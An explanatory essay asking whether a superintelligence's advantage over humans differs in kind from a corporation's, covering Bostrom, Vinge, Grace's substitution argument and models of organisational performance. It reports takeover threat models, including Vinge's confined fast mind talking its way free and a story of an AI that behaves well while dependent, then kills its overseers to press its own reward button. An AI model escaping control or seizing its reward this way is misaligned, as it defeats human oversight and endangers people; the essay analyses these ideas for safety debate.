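# Does a superintelligence's advantage over humans differ in kind from a corporation's advantage over its employees?

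## What would make the gap a difference in kind?

Corporations regularly do work that no single person in them could do. The best airliner that Boeing can design is very likely far better than the best one that any single Boeing engineer could design. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, makes this comparison. No engineer understands the whole aircraft, but somebody understood the wing, somebody else understood the fuel pumps, and other people checked that the parts would work together. A patient outsider could in principle ask each of them and get every part of the design explained.

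A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of AI systems acting together, that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Suppose one designed an airliner. Like Boeing's designs, it might be too much for one engineer to understand but explainable, part by part, to a large enough group. Or it might rest on ideas that no group of people could follow, however long they worked at it. People have long experience of living with, and restraining, organisations that outperform them. How much of that experience applies to a superintelligence depends a good deal on which description is right, and the answer may differ from task to task.

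### Faster, more numerous or better

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from dealing with other people to making scientific discoveries and judging wisely. He left open whether it would be one computer, a network of computers or living brain tissue, but he excluded companies and the scientific community. He wrote that these can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they are much worse than a single brain at many things, such as holding a conversation in real time.

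Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) includes groups and distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which are summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book's third chapter. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves when more are added or they are better organised. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, though it need not be any faster than they are. The guide compares these to the ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. It suggests that the collective form may not belong with the other two, since putting many minds together looks like a means of getting faster or better results rather than a separate way of being intelligent.

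Corporations come closest to the collective form, according to AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles about AI risk. They do not meet Bostrom's definition, which, according to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, requires a group to vastly outperform every current cognitive system, including today's companies and states, across many very general domains. AISafety.info adds that corporations have neither of the other two advantages, since no company could hire enough programmers to write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity as Einstein did. The operating system claim is hard to dispute, but the Einstein claim is a guess about history that nobody can test.

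The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had drawn a similar line two decades earlier, while arguing that people could not keep a superhuman machine safely locked up. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) asks readers to imagine being confined to a house, with only a narrow channel of communication to masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would do a year of thinking in about half a minute of the masters' time. Vinge thought that, over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. He called this fast but otherwise human-like mind "weak superhumanity", and he used "strong superhumanity" for a mind that is better than a human mind and not merely faster. To illustrate the difference, he suggested that a dog's mind run at enormous speed would not reach any human insight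 even after a thousand years of dog life, though he added that a cleverly rewired dog's mind might be different.

Vinge's weak form is Bostrom's speed superintelligence, and his strong form is roughly Bostrom's quality superintelligence. Vinge's example of a sped-up dog mind illustrates that speed need not produce quality. It does not establish the disputed claim that a mind could exist that stands to humans as humans stand to dogs, and Vinge himself said it was hard to describe precisely what strong superhumanity would be like.

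### Degree and kind

A difference in degree is a gap that more people, more time or better organisation could close. The research group AI Impacts gives everyday examples in *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one, and a hospital can treat many more kinds of illness than anyone who works in it. Someone who wanted to match either would know to hire people.

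A difference in kind is a gap that no feasible amount of people, time or organisation could close. A calculation that would occupy the whole human race for ten thousand years is possible in principle but not feasible, so a difference that is only a matter of quantity can still be one of kind. This definition does not require a superintelligence to have some special ingredient that human brains lack.

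Even if intelligence increases from a person to a committee to a corporation to a superintelligence without crossing a sharp line, it doesn't follow that a superintelligence is just a bigger corporation. Arbital's article calls that inference the continuum fallacy. A lump of uranium can grow gram by gram, with no gram looking different from the last, yet beyond a certain mass it sustains a chain reaction. Arbital's remedy is to go through particular abilities and ask whether corporations fully have each one. But the uranium example shows only that a smooth scale can have an important threshold, not that the scale of intelligence has one. Anyone who believes it does still has to say where the threshold is and why it matters.

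The scale is also open to question. *AI as IA* (2025), a work on using AI to augment human intellect, observes that writers typically explain superintelligence by starting from general human intelligence and treating "super" as more of the same. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more critical, arguing that Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil seem to assume that intelligence is one-dimensional, so that all intelligent agents can be ranked in a single order, and that neither discusses intelligence at any length. This criticism has some merit. A company is far better than a person at designing aircraft and far worse at conversation, and it is not clear what one would learn by averaging the two.

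*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, places machine intelligence on a continuum using the Legg-Hutter score, an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. The report uses the score as a theoretical anchor and does not propose to measure anything with it. Genewein and colleagues also expect real systems to be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, which is a reason to ask about degree and kind one task at a time. For example, an AI system could differ from human organisations only in degree at designing aircraft but in kind at designing proteins. Even a difference in kind would not make a system all-powerful, because, as Genewein and colleagues note, limits from physics and the theory of computation would still apply to a superintelligence.

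### Producing, recognising and being in time

"Could people close the gap?" is still ambiguous, because people may want to do the work themselves, only check it, or stop it. The question is clearer when split into three tests. Their names are working labels, not established terms in the literature.

The production test is whether enough well-organised people could produce the same result. For example, no one person could count the votes of a national election in one night, but teams in counting halls across a country routinely do.

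The recognition test is whether people who are shown a result could tell what it is and whether it is good. Someone who cannot pick a lock can still see that the door is open, but may have no idea whether their car needed the new gearbox a mechanic fitted.

The timing test is whether people could do either of these things in time to matter. A bank customer would recognise a fraudulent transfer at a glance, but if they don't read the statement until a month later, the money will be gone.

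People produced Boeing's airliner, and other people can inspect it part by part before it carries passengers. Vinge's fast prisoner also thinks of nothing beyond a human mind, so with enough years the masters could have worked out every step of the escape. They would certainly recognise an empty house, but they think too slowly to stop the escape in time. A speed superintelligence could therefore differ from people in degree on production and recognition but, in practice, differ in kind on timing.

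Humans could not produce what a quality superintelligence produces, more or less by definition, but whether they could recognize good work from it is an open question. Doctors can test whether a new drug cures patients in a trial without understanding how anyone thought of the molecule. Advice on how to run an economy over thirty years is much harder to judge, like the gearbox. People's ability to notice and respond to what an AI system does depends mainly on recognition and timing, so a "no" on production is less alarming by itself than it sounds, since most people could not produce most of the things they own.

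### Compared with whom?

A corporation's advantage and a superintelligence's advantage also have different baselines. A corporation is compared with one employee, who is a fairly low bar for a group of a hundred thousand and is also part of that group. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers, in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), points out that most of what a corporation knows is in the minds and skills of its members. A superintelligence should be compared with humanity as a whole, which has universities, companies, governments and AI tools of its own, and is not part of the superintelligence.

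Writers on superintelligence have not always been careful to distinguish outperforming individuals from outperforming groups. The mathematician I. J. Good's definition from the 1960s, which Vinge quotes, describes a machine that could far surpass the intellectual activities of "any man however clever", and Bostrom's 1998 definition refers to the best human brains. Both compare the machine with individuals. Genewein and colleagues compare it with groups, and they are unusually specific about the size. They require a superintelligent system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, across virtually all domains and in a tenth of the time or less. With twenty thousand experts, the system would have to outperform 200,000 person-years of skilled work in a year at most.

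These thresholds are far apart. A system could be better than every living individual at every intellectual task and still be outperformed by a specialised research field, or by Boeing. A headline calling an AI system "smarter than any human" could be true even if human organisations still comfortably outperformed it. Genewein and colleagues place a related case, a system that matches human experts across a broad range of tasks but does not exceed them, between human-level AI and superintelligence as they define it.

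An individual facing an AI system should therefore be compared with an employee facing a corporation, and humanity facing a superintelligence should be compared with the rest of society facing a corporation. No corporation outperforms the rest of society put together. The claim that people already live with superhuman organisations draws on real experience, but only of organisations that outperform a person while remaining much smaller than the world around them. We can learn little from it about the case where the rest of the world is the weaker party.

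Humanity is a moving baseline, because people with better tools can do more. Genewein and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by first building a superintelligence and then giving it the task. Similarly, according to the guide to Bostrom's chapter, the three forms of superintelligence are directly good at different things but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually build the others. If building a superintelligence to do the task counted as matching it, no gap would ever be one of kind. Genewein and colleagues rule this out by giving their imaginary experts only the technology of 2010 and only ten years. A looser rule seems better for judging whether real people could keep up, since they will have newer technology. It would let them use whatever AI tools they have, short of a superintelligence. The drawback is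 that the human side then gets stronger as its tools improve, so a gap that is one of kind today might be one of degree in five years, provided that people can trust the tools.

Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter definition, under which a system is superintelligent if it performs about as well alone as it does with help from a large group of humans. They decided against using it, partly because it might set a much higher bar. But it does show how such a system would differ from a corporation like Boeing, which would be just buildings and materials without its people.

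### What acts when a corporation acts

The comparison assumes that a corporation itself acts, and is not just a name for a group of people who act. The philosopher Peter French defended this view in 1979, and *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) sets out his argument. French holds that a corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisational flow chart and rules for making decisions. This structure takes what various people intend and do, ranks some of it below the rest, and combines it into a decision of the corporation. For example, a company's engineers might want to delay an aircraft by a year, while the sales staff want to deliver it now and the finance department wants to cancel it. If the board votes under the company's rules for a six-month delay on a reduced budget, that is the company's decision, even if nobody there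 wanted it.

Manuel Velasquez, French's most persistent critic, replied that actions always originate in the members, and that the corporation only carries out and shapes what they intend. He held that people literally have intentions because they have conscious minds, while a corporation has them only "as if", as when a court may find it convenient to treat it as having them. Christian List, building on work with Philip Pettit, takes French's side on different grounds. For List, an agent is anything that represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on the two together. He argues that firms, courts and states meet that description, and that social scientists could not make sense of what they do without treating them as agents.

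This dispute matters a great deal for blame but less for the comparison with AI. Whether people can keep up with a corporation depends on what it can do, and Velasquez does not deny that corporations get things done, so List's sense of agency is enough for the comparison. Kuipers gives the example of Apple firing its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which he argues could not have happened if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent. He grants that one can also describe the firing as office politics among senior managers, but replies that office politics is part of how a corporation makes decisions.

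A corporation's goals are harder to identify. The usual answer is shareholder value, which has some support from American courts. In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders. Kuipers finds the law looser than people think, since directors may consider employees, customers or the environment as long as they can justify it by the long-term interests of the shareholders. He also thinks that competition selects for corporations that are good at surviving, whatever their charters say. A company's existence would be threatened if all its shareholders tried to cash out at once, so to last, it has to persuade them to stay invested, which is a goal of the corporation and not quite the same as serving the shareholders.

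Arbital's article describes a corporation as having "pseudo-goals" because its executives have interests of their own. One executive may pass up a profit for the company out of fear of personal prosecution, and others may be lazy. A commenter on AI Impacts' page says that a company's share price often rises as soon as it fires its chief executive, which suggests that many investors had seen the same mistake for years but couldn't correct it. Arguments that infer what a superintelligence would do from the claim that "corporations single-mindedly maximise profit" therefore start from a premise that is only roughly true.

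## What has the comparison with corporations been used to argue?

Writers who liken corporations to artificial minds disagree about what follows. Some conclude that corporations are the real danger and that fear of AI distracts people from it. Others point out that corporations have, on the whole, made people much richer, and expect AI to turn out similarly well. A more cautious group observes that governments and courts keep corporations more or less under control, and hopes to learn from this how to control AI. Since the same comparison is used to support both alarm and optimism, it can't be the main support for either. Both conclusions also depend on a judgement about how good or bad corporations have been, and on an assumption that AI would resemble them in whatever made them so.

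### Corporations as the real danger

Kuipers believes the risk of robots taking over the world is very small. He doesn't argue for this at length, because he is concerned with the artificial agents that already exist, in which he includes companies, governments, unions and churches. For-profit corporations worry him most. They have no fixed lifespan, so their wealth can compound for many decades, and he thinks the largest, such as Exxon, are more powerful than most states. Since the US Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision of 2010, they can also spend freely to influence voters, who elect the people who write the laws on corporations. In his pessimistic scenario, humans survive but are subjugated, a position he compares to that of chickens and dairy cows. He thinks people can still avoid this by holding corporations to the same responsibilities as any other member of society.

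The science-fiction writer Charles Stross called corporations "very old, very slow AIs" in a talk to a computing congress in Leipzig in December 2017, published as *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018). He compares them to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which ends up using all the metal in the solar system. Every company needs revenue to survive, whatever its official purpose, so revenue becomes a goal that all companies share. His main example is the car industry. He argues that, together with oil companies, road builders and insurers, it kills about one and a quarter million people a year in accidents as a side effect of selling cars. But this example involves several industries with no board of directors in common, which makes it much less like a single agent than Boeing or Apple. Stross also credits regulation with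 making cars far safer than they were in the 1930s.

Stross thought the idea that self-improving AI would soon transform the world was a religious story in disguise, and in 2017 he saw little evidence that human-like, self-directed AI was coming. He was not trying to warn anyone about superintelligence. O'Reilly's *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* later repeated his suggestion that people have already created paperclip maximisers.

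Ted Chiang, another science-fiction writer, published a similar comparison in the same month. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is built to pick strawberries and destroys civilisation to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it odd that such a machine could solve problems no human can, yet never consider whether its plan was a good idea. He calls the ability to consider this insight, and says corporations are machines that lack it. The people who run them presumably have insight, but the market doesn't reward them for using it. He concludes that technologists who fear AI are sincere, but that they imagine it behaving like their own companies. He is far more concerned about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about such an AI.

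### Whether a resemblance is evidence

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, answered Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He accepts much of the comparison. In his view, capitalism pushes relentlessly for money, as evolution does for reproduction, and a future superintelligence might push just as hard for its own goal. But he denies that this likeness makes fears about AI absurd. Fusion power plants would resemble stars because both work on the same principle, he argues, but nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build one.

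Alexander also distrusts explaining a belief by the psychology of the people who hold it, because with a little ingenuity anyone can do this to any belief. As a parody, he suggests that physicists came up with black holes because their own superstars suck up the money that should go to the humanities. He also says the worry about AI did not start in Silicon Valley, since Bostrom, an Oxford professor, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it before technology billionaires took it up.

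Several of his readers defended Chiang, saying that he was writing about capitalism and only used AI to illustrate it. This is fair to most of the essay, but Chiang also says that the fears need not reflect a real threat, and two of his points don't depend on anyone's psychology. One is that superintelligence is so poorly defined that it could take almost any form, such as a harmless mathematician. One commenter replied that if it could take any of a billion forms, there is no reason to assume that most of them are safe to live with. Chiang's other point is that a truly intelligent machine would have insight, which is hard to reconcile with his own description of corporations. They consist of people who are capable of insight, and they still don't act on it. Alexander gives the example of Facebook, whose staff know that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, but which has no incentive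 to act on this. If corporations are a guide, an agent can understand that its goal is bad by human standards and still pursue it, as people who worry about AI have been saying.

Worrying about corporations is also compatible with worrying about superintelligence. Another of Alexander's commenters pointed out that the most likely builders of very powerful AI are corporations whose main aim is money, so anyone who distrusts corporations has an extra reason to worry about what they build. The University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* reports a later interview in which Chiang said that most fears about technology are really fears about how capitalism will use it. Someone can accept that and still expect the technology to be dangerous.

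Arbital's article names several of these mistakes. It classes "corporations are superintelligences!" as an example of the noncentral fallacy, which is treating an atypical member of a category as a typical one. It says that someone who calls corporations "the real danger", without first arguing that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely, is derailing the discussion. It calls the optimistic argument, that superintelligence is no more dangerous than corporations, the fallacy of "precedented therefore harmless". The article makes these charges only to the extent that the differences between a corporation and a superintelligence matter to the question at hand. The charge of derailing seems too strong for someone who simply prefers to write about corporations. It fits better where Kuipers and Stross play down the risk from AI, since nothing they say about corporations supports that forecast.

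Another weakness of the optimistic use is that a good record is weak evidence about an agent that is still gaining power and whose goal only overlaps with what people want. A 2013 blog post, Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, illustrates this with a story about an AI that people reward by pressing a button. The AI behaves well as long as it needs them, but once it is powerful enough, it kills them and arranges for the button to press itself. The author asks whether the pursuit of profit could go the same way. For a long time, companies made money mainly by making things people wanted, but at some point it might be more profitable to reshape the world to suit themselves. The author admits that these thoughts are hastily put together and offers little evidence beyond the influence of money on American politics, but the possibility is enough to show why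 a good record is weak evidence.

The most modest use of the comparison is to look for ways of controlling AI in how corporations are controlled, since AI need only be similar enough for some of the same methods to work. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026) takes a related approach, with the law as its model. Legislators and courts have worked for centuries on problems very like the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people want. Most commentators have seen the law as a way to penalise AI systems that behave badly, but the article proposes also using statutes and court decisions to teach them how to behave. Stross, however, thinks that the law already works poorly against corporations that resort to corruption, and that it would work even worse against AI systems that change faster than courts and parliaments can. Chiang finds it ironic that people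 hope to align AI with human goals when they haven't done the same with Facebook and Amazon. Before using a method of controlling corporations on AI, one would at least want to know why it works on corporations and whether the same reason applies to AI.

### Putting "corporation" in place of "AI"

Katja Grace, of AI Impacts, uses the comparison more carefully in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She begins by summarizing, in three steps, the standard argument that AI will probably cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

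1. Superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed. Goal-directed systems are useful, training may produce them even when nobody intends it, and a system with inconsistent preferences is under some pressure to make them consistent.
2. Their goals will probably be so bad that the future they aim for is about as bad as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to specify human values or how to give an AI system a particular goal, and most goals give a system a reason to try to control everything.
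3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they could take control of it from humans. They might do so quickly, through superior technology and strategy, or gradually, by accumulating resources and power.

Grace then puts "corporation" in place of "AI system". The claim about goal-directedness carries over well enough, since a company does better if it pursues its goals consistently. A few details, such as the reference to machine-learning training, don't apply to companies, but she doesn't think the argument depends on them. The claim about bad goals hardly needs rewriting. Her summary of the original argument already gives "maximize company revenue" as an example of a goal that is useful for a while and disastrous later, and many real companies have nearly that goal. It is also hard to give a company a precise goal, since the founders' successors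 may reinterpret the mission statement. The claim about control becomes that corporations are far more capable than any individual, so they too should be able to gather money and influence until they control the future.

If the argument about AI works, it also implies that corporations will very likely ruin the future. Grace agrees that it points at real problems with corporations, but people don't generally consider those problems an existential threat. If the conclusion about corporations is false, at least one of the argument's premises must be false or missing. Grace mentions three possible reasons corporations don't destroy the world: they consist of humans, who can rein them in somewhat; they may not be smart enough; or they may not be coherent enough, meaning that they don't pursue any one goal consistently. If one of these is the explanation, she says, the argument has to include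 it, so that the argument applies to AI and not to corporations.

Unlike Chiang, Grace doesn't infer that the fear of AI is mistaken. She guesses that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see how anyone could think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely. Someone could accept her objection to the argument and still find a better one for the same conclusion.

One of two places where the substitution can be challenged is the word "superhuman". Grace uses it for systems that are somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Corporations meet that standard, at least on some tasks, but they wouldn't meet the much higher one that Genewein and colleagues set for superintelligence. An argument that is only about superintelligence in that sense doesn't apply to Boeing, so the substitution can't be made. But anyone who makes that argument has accepted Grace's suggestion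 that corporations are not smart enough, and still has to show that AI systems will be.

The other is the claim that the corporate version has a false conclusion. That conclusion is that the future will be bad, and the argument allows corporations to take control gradually, with no deadline. Kuipers notes that modern corporations have existed for only a few centuries. Someone who shares his fear of subjugation could therefore accept the corporate version and say that its prediction has not fully come true yet. The record so far is still some evidence against it, though. According to Stross, the typical lifespan of a company on the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20. This doesn't rule out a slow concentration of power, since a company's wealth passes to the buyer when it is acquired, but it is not what one would expect if each corporation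 were steadily gaining control over the future.

### Replies to the substitution

One reply is that corporations have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. Each employs only a small share of the world's people, and its employees want different things and are hard to coordinate, so it can't keep getting much smarter by hiring. AI developers, by contrast, have good reasons to keep making their systems more capable. People want to achieve very difficult things, such as preventing all diseases, and competition makes some tasks even harder. For example, a political party whose opponent has an excellent AI system for placing advertisements needs a better one. If this continues, some AI systems will eventually be able to overpower humanity.

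This reply supplies a missing premise by replacing the claim that AI systems will be somewhat better than the best human with the claim that they will keep improving until they can overpower everyone else. The new claim is much less plausible for corporations. But it needs its own defence, because the ability required to overpower humanity also rises. A soldier with a machine gun could defeat many ancient spearmen, but no single soldier can take over a modern city, because other people have machine guns too. Similarly, people may have trustworthy AI systems to help them hold the dangerous ones in check. So the reply works only if AI systems also improve faster than the defences against them, or side with one another against people.

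Another reply is that Grace chose the wrong organisations. The governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any corporation, and if the most powerful AI systems are the ones to worry about, the most powerful human organisations are the natural comparison. Governments have a worse record than corporations. They have built large nuclear arsenals and have apparently come close to using them many times, and some have seized enormous power and brought disaster on their people. Corporations might have behaved no better with the same freedom. No government would let them have nuclear weapons, so they deserve little credit for having none.

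The example of governments casts doubt on the claim that superhuman organisations aren't deadly, but it doesn't identify anything that AI would have and corporations lack. Nor does it show that the standard argument is right, since no government has ever ruled everyone or shown signs of lasting forever. It does count against Grace's suggestion that corporations are safe because they consist of humans, since governments also consist of humans and have still put a large part of humanity at risk. Corporations may be fairly safe partly because governments have authority over them, rather than because their members are human.

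Arbital's article criticises the analogy, but it comes closest to giving Grace what she asks for. Several of the differences it describes between corporations and a paperclip maximiser match her suggestions. Even a tobacco company is made up of people who would object to being turned into paperclips. Employees also face personal legal risk. If a company assassinated a rival's chief executive, the employees who took the greatest legal risks would not receive all of the benefit, so they have little reason to do it. On coherence, the article observes that directors and employees won't do literally anything to keep the company alive. On intelligence, it says that corporations make little effort to improve how they think. Very few have tried internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on future events, perhaps because the results tend to embarrass overconfident managers.

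The article also mentions a difference that is not among Grace's three. A corporation operates among other corporations, governments and trading partners that think as fast as it does. An AI system that improved itself very quickly might turn a two-month lead over the next project into an enormous one, and then have no equals to bargain with. This difference is a plausible candidate for the missing premise, though it depends on how fast such a system could improve and how much power its intelligence would bring.

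The article says that a paperclip maximiser, unlike a corporation, actually wants to kill all opposition. That is true of the paperclip maximiser because its inventors described it that way. The standard argument has to prove, among other things, that real AI systems would want something similar, so anyone who uses this contrast as a premise is assuming what they need to prove.

### What remains to be settled

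If corporations are safe because they consist of people, it matters how the people make them safe. Employees might refuse to do something monstrous, or share enough interests with everyone else that the company never considers it. Refusing might not help much, because, as Stross points out, a company can replace anyone who doesn't perform their assigned task. Kuipers imagined the extreme case, a financial corporation with no humans in it, not even shareholders. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has since announced a legal category of "non-human corporations" that AI agents could run and in which human shareholders would be optional, according to AI Directory's *FT column warns against AI agents legal personhood*. Would laws and rivals keep such a company behaving as companies do now, or does that depend on having people inside it?

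The question about intelligence is how much smarter than a corporation an AI system would have to be, and Grace gives an example in which a small margin is enough. Suppose that several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine, but nobody can solve one of difficulty ten. Then humanity as a whole can't either, and the first AI system that can solve a ten overtakes the best human and all of humanity at once. The example assumes that mathematicians can't solve a ten by working together, which is true of only some problems. Taking over the world would also require more than solving a ten, and Grace doubts that intelligence brings as much power as the standard argument requires.

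Coherence may be the hardest of the three to assess, because it isn't clear how much of it an AI system would have or would need to be dangerous. Grace imagines AI systems that try to make Walmart profitable roughly as a person would, with plans and forecasts, and that never think of manipulating everybody's brains to do it. She doubts that such systems would inevitably become more single-minded. For example, suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears and prefers pears to apples. If it notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences will still be circular. She also thinks that customers may not want very single-minded systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. But if people ask an AI system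 for something that nobody has ever achieved, it will have to find a new way of doing it, and some of the new ways will be harmful even if the system's preferences are inconsistent. So an AI system might be no more coherent than a corporation and still be much more dangerous, depending on what people ask it to do and how good it is at finding ways to do it.

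## How much can an organisation outperform its members?

To judge how much smarter than a corporation an AI system would have to be, we need to know how much smarter a corporation is than its members. That varies enormously with the task. A large accounting firm can check more invoices in a day than one accountant could in a lifetime, but if it had to win a game of chess, it might do best to hire a strong player and let that player choose every move. Organisations outperform their members in several ways, each with its own limit.

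### Specialists

A law firm that handles a merger may need experts in tax, competition, pensions and employment law. Few lawyers know all four well, so the firm's advice as a whole is better than any one lawyer's. But its advice on tax is only as good as its best tax lawyer's. Specialisation lets an organisation cover more fields than any one person can, but it doesn't make the organisation better in any field than its best specialist.

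This limit is less severe when the specialists' work goes into a single product. Each part of Boeing's airliner may be no better than the best human work of its kind, but no engineer could produce the whole alone. People also get better at a job when they do only that job, so a firm of specialists has more skill in each field than a firm of generalists. The gap between a firm and one employee can therefore be very large, but it remains a difference in degree.

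### Splitting the work

Checking invoices is a parallel task, meaning that different people can do parts of it at the same time. In a serial task, each step has to wait for the one before, so extra workers don't speed it up. Someone on a treasure hunt can't send a friend ahead to the tenth clue, because they need the ninth to find it. Most real work is a mixture, and Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives the greatest speed-up that extra workers can bring:

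S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

N is the number of workers, p is the share of the work that they can divide among themselves, and S is how many times faster they finish than one worker would. Suppose that a project would take one person ten years and that 90% of the work can be divided. A thousand people could do those nine years of work in a little over three days, but the rest would still take a year. They would finish only 9.9 times faster than one person, and even a million people would not quite reach ten times. If 99% of the work could be divided, a thousand people would finish 91 times faster. Finding a way to divide more of the work can therefore speed up a project far more than adding people.

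Amdahl's law also overstates how much an organisation gains by adding people, because it leaves out the time they spend keeping one another informed. A group of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten people and 499,500 for a thousand. If every pair in a company of a thousand talked for one minute a week, each employee would spend nearly 17 hours a week on it. Companies avoid this with a hierarchy. If everyone except the person at the top reports to one boss, a thousand people need only 999 links. But an engineer's worry may then have to pass through three or four managers, each of whom summarises it, before it reaches anyone who can act on it.

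An organisation can increase throughput, the amount of work finished in a given time, much more than it can reduce delay, the time one piece of work takes from start to finish. Three hundred translators could translate a 300-page report in roughly the time one of them needs for a page, but they could not translate a single sentence faster than the quickest of them. An organisation is often slower than a person. If five managers have to approve a decision in turn and each takes a day, the decision takes a working week, even if any of them could have made it alone in an hour. Arbital concludes that corporations have no basic speed advantage over the people in them, whereas an AI system might think much faster than any person.

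The difference between throughput and delay helps to settle an argument among readers of *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One reader objected that organisations suffer from severe diminishing returns, and another answered, "Yet they rule the world anyway." A third said that computer networks can grow almost without diminishing returns if the aim is to process more data rather than the same data faster. In a well-designed network, total communication grows only in proportion to n log n, which for a thousand machines is about 10,000 rather than half a million. A sceptic replied that not every problem divides so neatly, and that Google and Amazon have to build data centres in different parts of the world to keep delays down. Both can be right, since one was mainly describing throughput and the other delay,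 and a corporation can do more work as it grows without becoming quick.

### The best of a thousand ideas

Coming up with a good idea is hard to divide into parts, but an organisation can ask many people for ideas and use the best one. As a simple model of how much this helps, suppose that an advertising agency needs a slogan, and the quality of each person's suggestion follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. About two thirds of suggestions then score between 80 and 120. If the agency collects n independent suggestions and always picks the best, the expected quality of its choice is 100 + 20m, where m is the average value of the largest of n draws from a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1). For ten draws, m is about 1.54, and for a thousand it is about 3.24.

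| Number of ideas | Independent ideas, perfect judge | Independent ideas, judge with r = 0.5 | Ideas correlated at 0.5, perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 131 | 115 | 122 |
| 100 | 150 | 125 | 135 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 132 | 146 |
| 8 billion | 228 | 164 | 191 |

With a perfect judge, the first ten people add 31 points, the next ninety add 19, and the next nine hundred add only 15. A score of 165 means that roughly one suggestion in 1,700 is that good. The units are arbitrary, so it doesn't mean the idea is 65% better than average. Any member of the group might have made the suggestion, and one person with a thousand fresh attempts would do as well as a thousand people with one attempt each. In practice, one person runs out of fresh ideas long before the thousandth attempt, so it helps to ask other people.

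Real organisations don't have perfect judges. If the person choosing rates each idea, the ratings will have some correlation r with true quality, where 1 is perfect judgement and 0 is guesswork. The top-rated idea owes its rating partly to quality and partly to luck, so its expected gain over an average idea is r times what a perfect judge would get. If r is 0.5, the expected quality of the idea chosen from a thousand falls from 165 to about 132, which is about what a perfect judge would get from twelve. With an idea from each of the 8 billion people on Earth, this judge would get 164, slightly less than a perfect judge gets from a thousand. A company with plenty of suggestions would therefore often gain more from a better judge than from more suggestions. A firm full of clever people can also make foolish decisions if the person who chooses among their ideas can't tell which are good. Collecting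 more ideas doesn't help a firm choose one that is so good that nobody could recognise it.

People's ideas are also not independent, because colleagues went to similar universities, read the same reports and talk to each other. Their ideas tend to be good or bad together, so the judge gains less by choosing between them. If the quality of any two ideas has correlation c, the gain is multiplied by √(1−c). With a correlation of 0.5, the best of a thousand ideas scores about 146, which fewer than sixty independent people could match. A company may therefore gain more from asking ten outsiders than from asking another hundred of its own staff.

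In this model, better thinkers help more than additional ones. If the average suggestion were worth 120 instead of 100, the best of a thousand would be worth about 185, and a group whose suggestions averaged 100 would need about 50,000 of them to match it. But the bell curve is an assumption, and it sometimes makes large groups look worse than they are. In businesses such as pop music, a few hits earn most of the money. If ideas worth four times as much were always sixteen times rarer, a hundred times as many ideas would make the best one about ten times as valuable. The model is therefore a poor guide to searches for a rare, enormous success, though it is a fair one for problems where good ideas are only somewhat better than average.

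### Building on earlier work

Everyone in the model starts from nothing, whereas real people build on what others have already worked out. Suppose ten people make suggestions, a perfect judge picks the best, and the next ten try to improve on it, so that their average suggestion is as good as the previous group's best. Each round adds about 31 points. After ten rounds they have made a hundred suggestions and reached about 408, far above the 150 that a hundred simultaneous suggestions would give. This example overstates the gain, since improvements usually get harder to find, but it shows why knowledge that people can store and pass on is so valuable. Of these methods, only this one could produce results that no participant could reach by starting from the beginning, even with many attempts. But the rounds have to follow one another, so this advantage takes time.

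Grace illustrates the value of stored knowledge with two imaginary people. Alice, a Stone Age genius, might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average American of this century, can order drinks from across the ocean. The intelligence behind Bob's advantage is mostly that of other people, many of them dead. He also benefits from banks, the internet and coordination among a great many people. Grace adds that today's geniuses live much as other people do, which suggests that being much cleverer than the people around you matters less than living among people with a large stock of knowledge.

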